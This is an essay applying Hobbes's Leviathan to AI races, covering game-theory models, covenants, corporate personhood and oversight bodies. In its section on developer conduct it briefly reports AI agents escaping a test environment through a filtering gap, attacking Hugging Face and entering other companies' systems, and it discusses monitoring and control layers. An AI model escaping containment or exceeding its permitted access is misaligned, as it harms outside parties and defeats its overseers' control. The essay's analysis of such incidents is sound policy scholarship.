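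The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for AI development to slow down, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Their companies have gone on competing. Hobbes would not call that hypocrisy if they would really stop once the others did, but he would ask what they were doing to bring about a general halt.

### The problem in numbers

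Hobbes gives no numbers, but a simple model makes it easier to see when he is right. Two sides each choose to restrain themselves or race, and each gets a score. The table gives one side's score under two sets of assumptions.

| What the two sides do | Racing alone wins | Racing alone endangers the racer too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| This side races, the other restrains | 4 | 2 |
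| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| This side restrains, the other races | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Racing scores 4 rather than 3 if the other side restrains itself, and 1 rather than 0 if the other side races. So both race and score 1, although both could have scored 3 by restraining themselves. A promise doesn't change these scores, but a penalty of more than 1 for racing would make restraint the better choice. Hobbes wants a common power to impose such penalties.

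However, rivals usually deal with each other more than once. Suppose they play this game repeatedly, and each restrains itself until the other races, after which both race for good. Let *d* be the weight a side gives the next round relative to the present one, from 0 if it cares only about the present to 1 if it cares about both equally. A side that breaks the agreement gains 1 point at once (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Those later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. Restraint holds if they are at least as large as the 1-point gain, which requires *d* to be at least 1/3. In general, the minimum *d* is the gain from cheating once divided by the gap between racing alone and both racing, which here is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1).

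A weight of 1/3 is low, so unenforced promises can survive among fairly impatient parties. But the calculation assumes that the other side notices a breach by the next round. A cheat who goes unnoticed keeps collecting the extra point, so the required weight rises to about 0.76 if discovery takes four rounds and about 0.91 if it takes twelve. For AI, the speed of detection may matter more than patience, since a government could run a secret training project for months before anyone found out.

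In the right-hand column, racing alone scores only 2, because the racer may lose control of what it builds, or the other side may attack to stop it. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*. Each side prefers to restrain itself if the other does, and to race if the other races. If *p* is the chance that the other side restrains itself, restraint scores 3*p* on average and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is more than 1/2. Each side then needs a reason to think that the other will probably hold back, but neither needs an enforcer.

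The threshold depends heavily on the scores. For Hobbes, a person who restrains himself alone may die as a result. If that outcome scores −100 instead of 0, restraint makes sense only when the other side is about 99 per cent likely to restrain itself. His rule about "any reasonable suspicion" then holds almost exactly.

Hobbes's people are also a mixture of modest ones, who belong in the right-hand column, and ones who enjoy conquest, who belong in the middle one. A modest government cannot tell which sort it is dealing with. If it thinks most of its rivals will race, it will race too, and then every other modest government has to count it among the likely racers. Distrust can therefore spoil an agreement that nearly everyone would have kept.

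The argument so far assumes that the victim of a breach can start racing again. If one breach wins for good, the cheat scores 4 in every later round instead of 1. That beats the 3 a round from keeping the agreement, so no weight on the future is enough to hold the agreement together. Caring more about the future makes a breach more tempting, because the gain continues in every later round. If a breach has only an even chance of winning for good, and otherwise leads both sides to race, restraint still needs a weight of at least 2/3. If the chance is two in three or more, no weight is enough.

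### The Fool

In chapter 15, Hobbes introduces a character he calls the Fool, after the fool in the Psalms who says in his heart that there is no God. The Fool admits that there are covenants and that people call it unjust to break them. But he asks whether breaking them might sometimes be reasonable, above all when the gain, such as a kingdom, is so great that the cheat can ignore both the blame and "the power of other men". Hobbes mentions Jupiter, who drove out his own father, and a point of English law under which an heir convicted of treason still inherits the crown, and his conviction lapses when he does.

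A government that expected its AI to make it safe from every other government would be reasoning like Hobbes's Fool, who thinks it rational to break a covenant when he gains by it. It would sign an agreement to slow down, wait for the others to do so, and finish building its AI.

Hobbes answers that people should judge an act by what they could foresee. Someone who does a thing that tends to his own destruction has acted unwisely, even if an accident saves him. Hobbes then argues that nobody in the condition of war can hope to survive without allies who defend one another. A man who announces that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies cannot expect them to accept or keep him except by mistake, and it would be foolish to stake his life on their mistakes. Hobbes adds that nobody can reasonably expect to succeed in seizing a kingdom, and that anyone who does succeed teaches others to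 do the same to him.

He offers this reply only for cases in which one side has already performed, or in which there is a power to make the other side perform. Where neither side has any security, he says, the promises are "no covenants". In the example of the two training halts, the reply gives the Chinese government a reason to keep its word in June, after the Americans have stopped. It gives the Americans no reason to stop in January, except some hope that China will find the argument convincing.

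The point about confederates still has some force in AI. A developer depends on chip makers, cloud providers, investors and its own engineers, and would lose some of them if it became known for cheating. Most states depend on allies for chips, intelligence or defence. In the repeated game, the 2 points that a cheat loses in each later round represent the loss of confederates, and they make keeping the agreement the better choice for anyone who puts a moderate weight on the future, as Hobbes argued.

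Hobbes's reply to the Fool is weaker against someone who cheats in secret. Hobbes argues against a man who "declareth" that he may break his word with reason, and a careful cheat declares nothing. Hobbes would say that the cheat is still relying on other people's errors. That is risky where people can see what their neighbours are doing, but much less so where the breach consists of running software in a building that already runs other software.

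Hobbes's argument is harder to apply if AI gives one government a decisive advantage. He holds that people need confederates because they are naturally equal. A government that could use an AI system to protect itself from all the others would no longer need anyone's help, so the threat of losing it would not be a deterrent. Hobbes would be left with his claim that nobody can reasonably expect an attempt to seize power to succeed. That was a fair generalisation about rebels in the seventeenth century, but it needs a new argument for AI.

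### Whether a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, come close to making that argument, though they do not mention the Fool. They write against Americans who want a crash programme, like the one that built the atomic bomb, to reach superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) before China does. They grant the racers two assumptions. The first is that whichever country builds superintelligence first gets a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The second is that states are rational, know what is at stake, and care most about surviving. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is a terrible idea.

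A rival that believed the first assumption would see the project as a threat to its own existence and have reason to attack early, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing country to avoid this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there is no race. It might hide the project, but data centres that size are almost impossible to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, in which case the race is so close that nobody has time for safety. Spying does not solve the problem, because the lead is worth little if rivals can steal the model, and they have more reason to attack if they cannot.

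The winner might also lose control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would require a very sudden leap in ability, since other countries could match or interrupt gradual progress, and that a sudden leap leaves the least time to work out how to control the result. They do not say how likely loss of control is in general. Finally, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so an American project to save liberal democracy might end it.

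Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Their illustrative scores, read in the order that fits their argument, are 10 for each side if both restrain, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. With those numbers, a side should hold back if it sees more than one chance in nine that the other will, so inspection could be "far from perfect" and still be enough. Katzke and Futerman agree with Hobbes that words are weak. They say that a public pledge puts a government's reputation at risk, but that no realistic pledge between states can outweigh a question of survival. Unlike him, they think that each side needs to know what the other is doing, and that there would be little need for anyone to enforce the agreement.

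Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only country that stops. They score that outcome at 0, barely worse than a race. Yet on their own first assumption, a country that stops while its rival succeeds is at the rival's mercy. If that score is changed to −100 and their other numbers stay the same, the trust required rises from 11 per cent to about 93 per cent. They could answer that a race which ends in nuclear war or a runaway system is nearly as bad as defeat. If both racing scores −90, the figure falls to about 56 per cent. Their conclusion therefore requires governments to believe that racing is almost as dangerous as losing, not merely that it is dangerous.

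They give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds off, which it considers just as disastrous. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, accepting a 10 per cent risk to everybody to avoid a 20 per cent risk to itself. An agreement changes that decision only if it lowers the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, which sounds feasible. But a government that put its own risk at 1 per cent would need an agreement that lowered China's chance to below 1 per cent, and no inspectors could promise that. So the more confident a government is in its own engineers, the stronger the assurance it needs about its rival before it will stop.

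President Trump does not seem to hold the beliefs that the argument requires. Condon reports that in September 2026, the same week he agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He thinks the fears are overblown and that his country is far ahead of China. A leader who believes both will act on the scores in the middle column of the table, whatever the true scores are. This supports Hobbes, whose people act on their own judgement of the danger. It does not refute Katzke and Futerman, because their claim is about what informed governments would do, and they name political will as the main obstacle.

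They also claim that the agreement would need little enforcement, because "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough". This still relies on force, since a country that cheats has to fear that the others will attack it, and each party would make that threat for itself. Hobbes allows that people fear the power of those they cheat, but he thinks this fear cannot hold them to their promises before there is a government, because nobody knows who is stronger until they have fought. Nuclear powers have a better idea of what a war would cost them than his individuals do, but they know less about whether a rival would really go to war over a data centre.

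Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating without learning military secrets, a difficulty Katzke and Futerman take from work on arms control. This is easiest when the banned technology looks different from others and the rest of the economy does not depend on it. They accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would be using its product yet. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change that. However, the companies that might build a superintelligence already train the largest models they can and sell them to the public, so an inspector would have to tell the banned project from work on the next commercial model.

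### What developers have promised, and done

Developers have been making promises to governments for several years. In 2023 fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), they promised to test their products internally and externally before release, guard against hackers and disloyal employees, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks. None of these promises limited what a company could train.

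In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they considered intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Many of them published such documents, but it is harder to leave a model unbuilt while a competitor builds it.

Anthropic openly addressed that possibility in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The policy sets safeguards that become stricter as Anthropic's models become more dangerous. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was passing one of the danger thresholds without equivalent ones, on the ground that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. This is close to Hobbes's reasoning, since Anthropic would accept a limit as long as others did but would not make itself prey if they did not.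 Anthropic would also decide for itself whether its rivals had crossed the line, as people in Hobbes's condition of war judge for themselves whether their fears are justified.

OpenAI has a longer history of relaxing its commitments. According to *Just Security*, it began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation that wanted to be free of any need to make a financial return. A little over three years later, it adopted a "capped-profit" structure so that it could raise money faster for computing power and staff. OpenAI moved away from its original promise because keeping up was expensive, not because anyone had cheated it. *Just Security* concludes that self-restraint by the industry will not preserve any prohibition that matters, since companies have every incentive to build more powerful models with few safeguards.

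OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 is harder to explain in that way. On 20 September one of its agents, working on a search task in a closed test environment, found a gap in the filtering of internet traffic and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. Five days later the company announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its newest models. It also said that it would never restart the training run in which the agent had escaped, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper. Condon quotes the company as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This was its second halt in three months. The first followed an attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described that halt as a shift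 of resources towards safety.

OpenAI went first, though no common power made it do so, and it did not ask its rivals to stop as a condition. On a simple reading of Hobbes, this should not happen. There is a better explanation in the right-hand column of the table. OpenAI had just seen that racing could hurt OpenAI, since its agents were getting it into trouble with governments and its own staff could not be sure of containing them. Stopping to protect itself was not a covenant with its rivals. Anthropic acted similarly after its own incidents. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training.

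The pause was also short. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives its end as 1 October, six days after the announcement. Customers could use ChatGPT throughout. On 29 September, with training still stopped, the company launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The halt set OpenAI back somewhat, but it was so short that the company kept its place in the race. Nobody has yet seen a leading developer stop for long enough to be overtaken, which is the case Hobbes is talking about.

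The companies' disclosures fit Hobbes's account less well. He holds that a covenant to accuse oneself is invalid without an assurance of pardon. Yet OpenAI reported its own agents' misbehaviour to the government agencies concerned, and Anthropic told two companies, before either had noticed, that its models had got into their systems. Perhaps they expected to be found out, or thought that confessing would harm them less than being discovered. In any case, the state did not force them to disclose this, though both companies do live under a government with courts and police.

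On 29 September the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding", in Basu's account, and praised the companies for policing themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". "Morally binding" describes an obligation in conscience, reinforced by something like an oath, which Hobbes thought was all that people without a government could manage.

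*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor assess it, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. Each company should also make sure that its models do not break into other people's systems. No company agreed to train less, or to stop if something went wrong. A company can therefore keep every part of the accord without giving its rivals much advantage, so the accord barely tests whether rivals can keep promises of restraint.

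*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December each company is to set up its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance. Everyone acts by the same day, so nobody has to go first, and each step is small enough that a company loses little if another fails to take it. This is a sensible way to get around the problem of the first performer without a sovereign. It works less well for a halt to training, where a single step may give away the lead. The pledges remain voluntary, Stan notes, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The first deadline is still weeks away, so there is no record of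 compliance to judge.

Hobbes says that nobody should judge a dispute if he stands to gain more from one side's victory than from the other's. Such a judge has taken "an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe", and nobody is obliged to trust him. The accord's auditors raise the same difficulty, because each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. Google's directors may learn whether Google's controls work, but they will learn nothing about Meta's. The accord gives the companies no new way to check on one another, and in the condition of war they would need that assurance before any of them stopped.

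## Whether a company can be a party to the contract

When the chief executives signed the White House accord, each made a promise on behalf of thousands of employees and shareholders. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, immediately before the covenant that founds the state, Hobbes sets out a theory of how one person can do that. The theory bears on whether a developer could be a party to such a covenant.

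### Authors and actors

Hobbes defines a person as someone whose words and actions count either as his own or as representing someone else's. He calls people who speak for themselves natural persons and people who speak for others artificial persons. He compares artificial persons to stage players, since *persona* was the Latin word for an actor's mask. If a lawyer signs a lease for a client, the lawyer is the *actor*, and the client, who owns the act, is the *author*. The lease binds the client as if he had signed it himself, but only within the limits of the lawyer's authority. Anyone who deals with an actor without finding out what authority he has does so "at his own peril".

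A crowd has many wills, so it cannot sign anything. Hobbes says it becomes one person when every member consents to the same representative, and that the unity lies in the representative, not in the crowd. A rector can represent a church and an overseer can represent a bridge, but objects cannot authorise anybody. The representative's authority has to come from the people who own or govern the object, so Hobbes says nobody can represent such things before there is a civil government.

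A company could be like the bridge or like the crowd, and either answer is awkward for anyone who wants developers to take the place of Hobbes's individuals. If OpenAI is like the bridge, it cannot be a person until there is a state, so it cannot help to found one. If it is like the crowd, the authors are the human beings behind it, and they would make the contract.

Scholars disagree about which human beings consent for a company. Mansell (2024), in *Who speaks for the corporation?*, argues that they are the shareholders, who form a single corporate person by authorising an assembly to act for them and are responsible for what it does in their name. Other readers of Hobbes trace a company's authority to the state that grants its charter. Fleming, in *The two faces of personhood*, notes that Hobbes uses "person" both for the one who represents and for the one represented, like an estate agent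 and the agent's client. Fleming thinks that Hobbes's state is a person only in the second sense, and that if Hobbes has any corporate agents, they are assemblies that represent other people. On all of these readings, somebody other than the company consents to the contract.

### Companies as subjects

In chapter 22 Hobbes says that only states are independent, and that every group formed inside a state is subordinate to its sovereign. This includes the trading companies of his day, which he knew first-hand because he had held shares in the Virginia Company in the 1620s. The sovereign creates such a company by a written grant that limits its powers, and ordinary law decides anything the grant doesn't cover. A company whose directors had unlimited power over its members would be a second sovereign, and Hobbes says that no ruler can have meant to create one. Nobody can flog or imprison a company,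 but the sovereign can fine it or dissolve it, and Hobbes calls dissolution a capital punishment for "artificial and fictitious bodies".

Developers are therefore already subjects, which limits what they can promise. Hobbes argues in chapter 18 that people who have set up a sovereign cannot lawfully covenant with one another "to be obedient to any other, in anything whatsoever, without his permission". The ban applies even to an overseer that deals only with AI. If Anthropic and Google put their training runs under an international body without asking Washington, Hobbes would call the agreement void. He adds that authority from a foreign power counts only as private authority inside another ruler's territory. He considers it unlawful for people to form bodies under such authority to build a faction against their own government.

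If the US government gave its permission, the body's right to halt a training run would come from Washington, which could presumably take it back. On Hobbes's terms, only states could cede oversight of developers, because only states have it. Hobbes also gives the sovereign the power to decide where subjects may trade abroad and in what goods, since some would otherwise sell an enemy the means to do harm. The US government uses this power when it restricts exports of advanced chips.

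American and Chinese developers have no common government, so a defender of the analogy could object that they are in a state of nature towards each other. Silver and Garofalo stress in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature* that, for Hobbes, the same person can be in the state of nature towards one party and out of it towards another. Soldiers on one side of a civil war, for example, are in it towards the enemy but not towards their comrades. Likewise, OpenAI may well be in it towards the Chinese developer DeepSeek, though not towards Anthropic. But OpenAI and DeepSeek would still negotiate as subjects, and each would need its own government's permission to promise the other anything.

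### Agreements among rivals

American developers already have a common power over them, a government whose courts can enforce contracts. So OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle sign an ordinary contract to pause development, with heavy damages for breach, without needing an international body to enforce it. The obstacle is antitrust law, which subjects agreements between rivals to close scrutiny, including agreements to hold back their products.

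Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause this year, in an essay on the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had already argued that fear of the law could deter companies even from testing one another's models for safety or sharing information about dangers. Lawfare points out that a cautious company may hold back merely because it thinks officials might act, even if that fear is unfounded. Companies also cannot easily find out what the law allows. According to Just Security, the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors are no longer in force, and an advance opinion from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission often takes months.

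Hobbes is just as suspicious of leagues between subjects. He says they are mostly unnecessary, because each subject can get what he is owed through the sovereign, and that they "savour of unlawful design". He worries about private force and faction, whereas competition law is about prices. But he also writes that merchants who incorporate gain a "double monopoly" as the only buyers and the only sellers, so that foreigners and people at home both get a worse price. A joint pause could have a similar effect. It might prevent a dangerous system from being built, or it might let the leading companies stop spending while they shut newcomers out, and the text of the agreement could be the same in both cases.

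But he condemns such leagues only when their purpose is evil or unknown to the government. A pause that the companies disclosed and the government approved would meet neither condition. Lawfare suggests a similar approach, in which Congress could create a safe harbour for cooperation on safety or copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

Rivals do cooperate when none of them has to give anything up. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that in April the three companies were sharing information to catch Chinese competitors who extract results from their models to improve their own. They did this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Cooperating against outsiders protects the lead of all three companies, which they would lose in a pause.

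Some of their employees have gone to the government instead. In July more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" asking Washington to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). Hobbes says a thousand men may lawfully sign a petition, but if they all come to deliver it they are a "tumultuous assembly", since one or two would be enough.

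### What a company lacks

Even if governments allowed developers to sign, the developers would still be unlike Hobbes's individuals, who fear being killed and have one body, one will and nowhere safe to go.

Silver and Garofalo examine the claim that market competition puts firms in something like a state of nature, so nobody should blame them for doing wrong to survive. One of their cases is Allied Irish Banks, which lent heavily to property developers before the 2008 crash. Its former chairman told the Irish parliament that if the bank had stopped lending, competitors would have welcomed its customers within a week. An AI developer could make the same argument against pausing alone. Silver and Garofalo answer that the excuse works only where doing right would threaten a party's vital interests. Most individuals in a firm cannot claim that, and a firm can claim it only on strong assumptions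 about corporate personhood. For readers who accept those assumptions, they treat competitive disadvantage as enough of a threat, and a leading developer that paused alone would probably face it. Anyone who rejects the assumptions but still wants to excuse the firm has to explain why losing customers is comparable to losing one's life.

Mergers show how a company's dissolution differs from a person's death. When one company buys another, the second may cease to exist in law while its staff keep their jobs and its shareholders get a good price for their shares. Directors sometimes work hard to arrange such a sale. A company can also survive being divided, as Alibaba did when the Chinese authorities split it into six. The threat of dissolution does frighten directors and investors, but they fear losing their jobs and money.

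The people who work for a developer can fear for their lives, and some do. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the July petition, compared a coming explosion in AI's abilities to a runaway nuclear reaction, and thinks people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he felt his company's breach of Hugging Face "viscerally". Both remarks appear in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hobbes thinks this fear inclines people to peace, but at work Gao and Altman are actors in his sense, and they can use the company's powers only as far as their commission allows.

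That commission comes with duties to investors. British law requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole, and the law of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, requires them to act in the best interests of the corporation. A board that gave an outside body final authority over what the company may build might be exceeding its own authority, and on Hobbes's account a covenant of that kind does not bind the author. Directors could reply that submission is good for investors if it prevents a disaster that would ruin the company along with everybody else. Courts usually leave such judgements to boards, so this reply might well succeed. But shareholders can elect a new board the next year, and it might try to withdraw from the agreement, whereas Hobbes's subjects give up their right permanently.

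Chesterman (2026) recounts in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and the board was being replaced. Those directors formally spoke for OpenAI, yet an overseer that had signed an agreement with them would have found within a week that they no longer controlled the company.

Even a board firmly in control cannot bind the engineers to the contract. A person who lays down the right of nature commits his own abilities, but a developer's abilities belong largely to employees who can resign. Engineers who disliked a pause could join a rival that had not signed, without breaking any promise of their own. Hobbes allows for this kind of dissent inside a company. A member who votes against a decision may record his protest and escape liability for it, whereas nobody may protest against a decree of the sovereign.

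A company can also move, by registering in another country or building its next data centre there. For Hobbes, it would only be changing sovereigns, since whoever enters another ruler's territory "is subject to all the laws thereof". But an overseer whose agreement was with the company would have to follow it from country to country. An agreement with a government covers everyone who builds in its territory, including new companies started by engineers who leave existing ones. This is a good practical reason for states to be the parties, even if we set aside Hobbes's rules about subjects.

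### Companies as powers in their own right

It may be naive, however, to call the largest developers subjects. Chesterman, who teaches law at the National University of Singapore, suggests that the most important divide in AI is between the public and private sectors, rather than between East and West or North and South. Universities did the early research, but by 2022 industry was releasing almost all the significant new AI models. Governments outside Europe have held back from passing new laws for fear of driving innovation elsewhere, and when they use existing ones, companies' lawyers outmatch theirs. Companies also have little role in the United Nations, and the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in 2024, only encouraged them to obey the law. If developers hold the real power, a treaty among states would bind the wrong parties.

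Chesterman compares today's technology giants to the English East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of the world's trade and had its own army. Chesterman grants that the technology companies lack that economic and military power, but their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The East India Company behaved like a state. According to the Transnational Institute, it negotiated with foreign rulers, coined money and flew its own flag.

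Yet the East India Company was always a subject in London. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, Parliament passed the Government of India Act 1858, which dissolved the company, gave its territories, armies and officials to the Crown, and replaced its directors with a minister answerable to Parliament. Silver and Garofalo's point about relativity fits the case, because the company dealt with Indian princes as a fellow sovereign even though Parliament could abolish it by statute. Its dissolution was what Hobbes called capital punishment, although its work in India continued under the Crown. The precedent is less comforting about timing, since Parliament dissolved the company only after a war, more than 250 years after it received its charter.

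Chesterman thinks governments could conceivably nationalise AI companies in the same way, if their systems became so essential to security or the economy that oversight was not enough. Governments could also break the companies up, but only China has managed that, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value. Chesterman thinks governments don't want a confrontation for now, because they worry about slowing innovation, falling behind rivals and losing elections. They still have the power to act, since the companies have no armies and the police can enter their data centres.

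Hobbes also worried about subjects who became too powerful. In chapter 29, on the diseases that kill a state, he compares monopolies to pleurisy, because they gather the public's wealth in a few private hands as inflamed tissue gathers blood. He warns against popular men whom people follow without knowing their aims, as the Romans followed Julius Caesar. He also complains of the great number of corporations, which he calls "many lesser Commonwealths in the bowels of a greater" and compares to worms in the gut. In *The State of the Company*, Jessen explains that Hobbes felt so strongly because his state and the bodies inside it have much the same structure, so he had to be very clear about which was above the other.

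Hobbes compares a state's many corporations to worms in a man's entrails, and his remedy is a stronger sovereign. He would regard a treaty that admitted Google as an equal of the United States as giving in to the corporations. His theory does let a company become a party in its own right in one case, when its government can no longer compel it. The company and the government would then have no common power over them, like the two sides in a civil war. Chesterman's case therefore depends on what governments can still make developers do.

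They have begun to use their powers, mostly by asking for information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will also have to publish frameworks, and they will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers.

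The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026) describes these powers. Of the four powers an oversight body would need, the Commission therefore has the power to require reports, a form of inspection and, within the European market, part of the halt order. None of these laws caps training. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, where the government still relies on their voluntary commitments.

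These governments can command companies but have so far chosen to command rather little. The extent of the European powers may soon become clearer. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as this month over their agents' escapes from test environments. The Next Web noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can reject a finished model but has no power over what a developer does with it in the laboratory, where these agents escaped.

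## What is handed over: full submission or a limited mandate

The European Union's member states gave the Commission some powers over AI models and kept the rest. They can amend the law, and any of them can leave the Union, as Britain did, whereas Hobbes's subjects can do neither. Anyone who uses his argument to support an oversight body has to say whether states would submit to it as subjects submit to a sovereign or only give it a limited mandate.

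### Renouncing, transferring and authorising

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguishes two ways of laying down a right. People *renounce* a right when they do not care who benefits, and *transfer* it when they intend the benefit for somebody in particular. Either way, they only take on a duty not to interfere afterwards. Nobody gains a new right, because in the condition of war everyone already has a right to everything.

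If the United States and China promised each other not to train models above a certain size, each would give up a freedom of its own, but nobody would gain the authority to order either of them to stop. Agreeing not to obstruct an overseer would not be enough either. A man who becomes king already has his own right of nature, and his subjects leave him free to use it. In chapter 28, Hobbes says that subjects do not give the sovereign the right to punish but strengthen him to use his own. A new international organisation has no right of nature, so states would have to lend it their authority.

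Pomona College's *Hobbes's Social Contract* points out that in the covenant in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, subjects both give up the right of governing themselves and authorise the sovereign to act as their representative. If states authorised an overseer in this way, its order to halt a training run in Texas would count as the American government's own act.

A limit on subject matter depends on who interprets it. In Hobbes's covenant, subjects accept the sovereign's acts as their own "in those things which concern the common peace and safety", which appears to be a limit. But in the same sentence they submit their judgements to the sovereign's, so the sovereign decides which things those are. An oversight body with a mandate over "dangerous AI" would be in a similar position if it also had the last word on what was dangerous. It could start with the largest training runs and go on to chip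 factories, published research and university courses, while still claiming to act within its mandate.

### The rights of the sovereign

Hobbes argues in chapter 18 that the sovereign has promised the subjects nothing, because they made their covenant with one another. The sovereign could not make a covenant with the people as a whole, since they are only a crowd until somebody represents them. If he made one with each person separately, any act that a subject later called a breach would be that subject's own act, because the subject had authorised it. And if some subjects said that he had broken his word and others denied it, there would be no judge to settle the matter, so it would return "to the sword again". The sovereign therefore cannot forfeit power by breaking a promise. Under such a covenant, a government that believed the overseer had been too lenient with its rival could not cite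 this as a reason to leave.

The sovereign also judges what peace requires and may act in advance to prevent trouble, on the principle that whoever has a right to the end has a right to the means. Hobbes derives many powers from this principle, including the powers to censor books, decide who owns what, hear disputes, make war, raise money for it, and choose all officials.

Hobbes thinks a ruler must keep control of the army, the courts, taxation and doctrine together. A ruler who gives up the army cannot enforce the courts' judgements, and one who gives up taxation cannot pay the army. If the ruler gives up control of doctrine, people will be frightened into rebellion. Hobbes would think that an oversight body with only the powers to require reports, inspect, limit and halt AI development could not enforce its decisions.

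Hobbes does let a sovereign hand over some powers, such as coining money, managing the estates of infant heirs and buying first in markets, because the sovereign can still protect the subjects without them. The countries that use the euro have handed over control of their money and kept their own armies. Supporters of a limited overseer could argue that control over AI is more like coinage than like the army. That is plausible for systems that answer customers' questions, but not for ones that find weaknesses in another country's networks, and the same model may do both. Hobbes adds that if a sovereign grants away an essential power while remaining sovereign, the grant is void. On his terms, the United States could not cede control of its military AI without giving up its sovereignty.

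Hobbes's claim that divided power always leads to war is false. Many federal states have been peaceful for a long time while dividing taxation, courts and armed forces between two levels of government. The United States has divided them under its constitution since 1789 with one civil war, which Hobbes might have counted as evidence for his view. He could still say that federations survive because somebody has the last word in a crisis.

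Hobbes's scheme does have a place for a limited overseer, as a minister. In chapter 19 he says that a king with limited power is not superior to those who can limit it, and so is their minister. In Sparta, the kings led the armies, but officials called ephors held sovereignty. An AI oversight body with a mandate from states would likewise be their minister. It might be very useful, but the states would still have no common power over them, and Hobbes would say they were still in a condition of war.

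### Rights nobody can give up

Even Hobbes's subjects keep the right to resist anyone who tries to kill, wound, chain or imprison them. He argues that people act voluntarily only for some good to themselves, so nobody who appears to give up this right can have meant to. A person can covenant to be killed for breaking a promise ("unless I do so, or so, kill me"), but cannot covenant not to resist the killer. Hobbes remarks that governments accept this in practice, since they send armed men to lead criminals to execution even though the criminals consented to the law.

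Under Hobbes's theory, a government could agree in an AI treaty that other parties may bomb its data centres if it cheats, but it could not bind itself to leave its air defences switched off during the attack. The United Nations Charter is close to this position, because it calls self-defence an "inherent right" of states.

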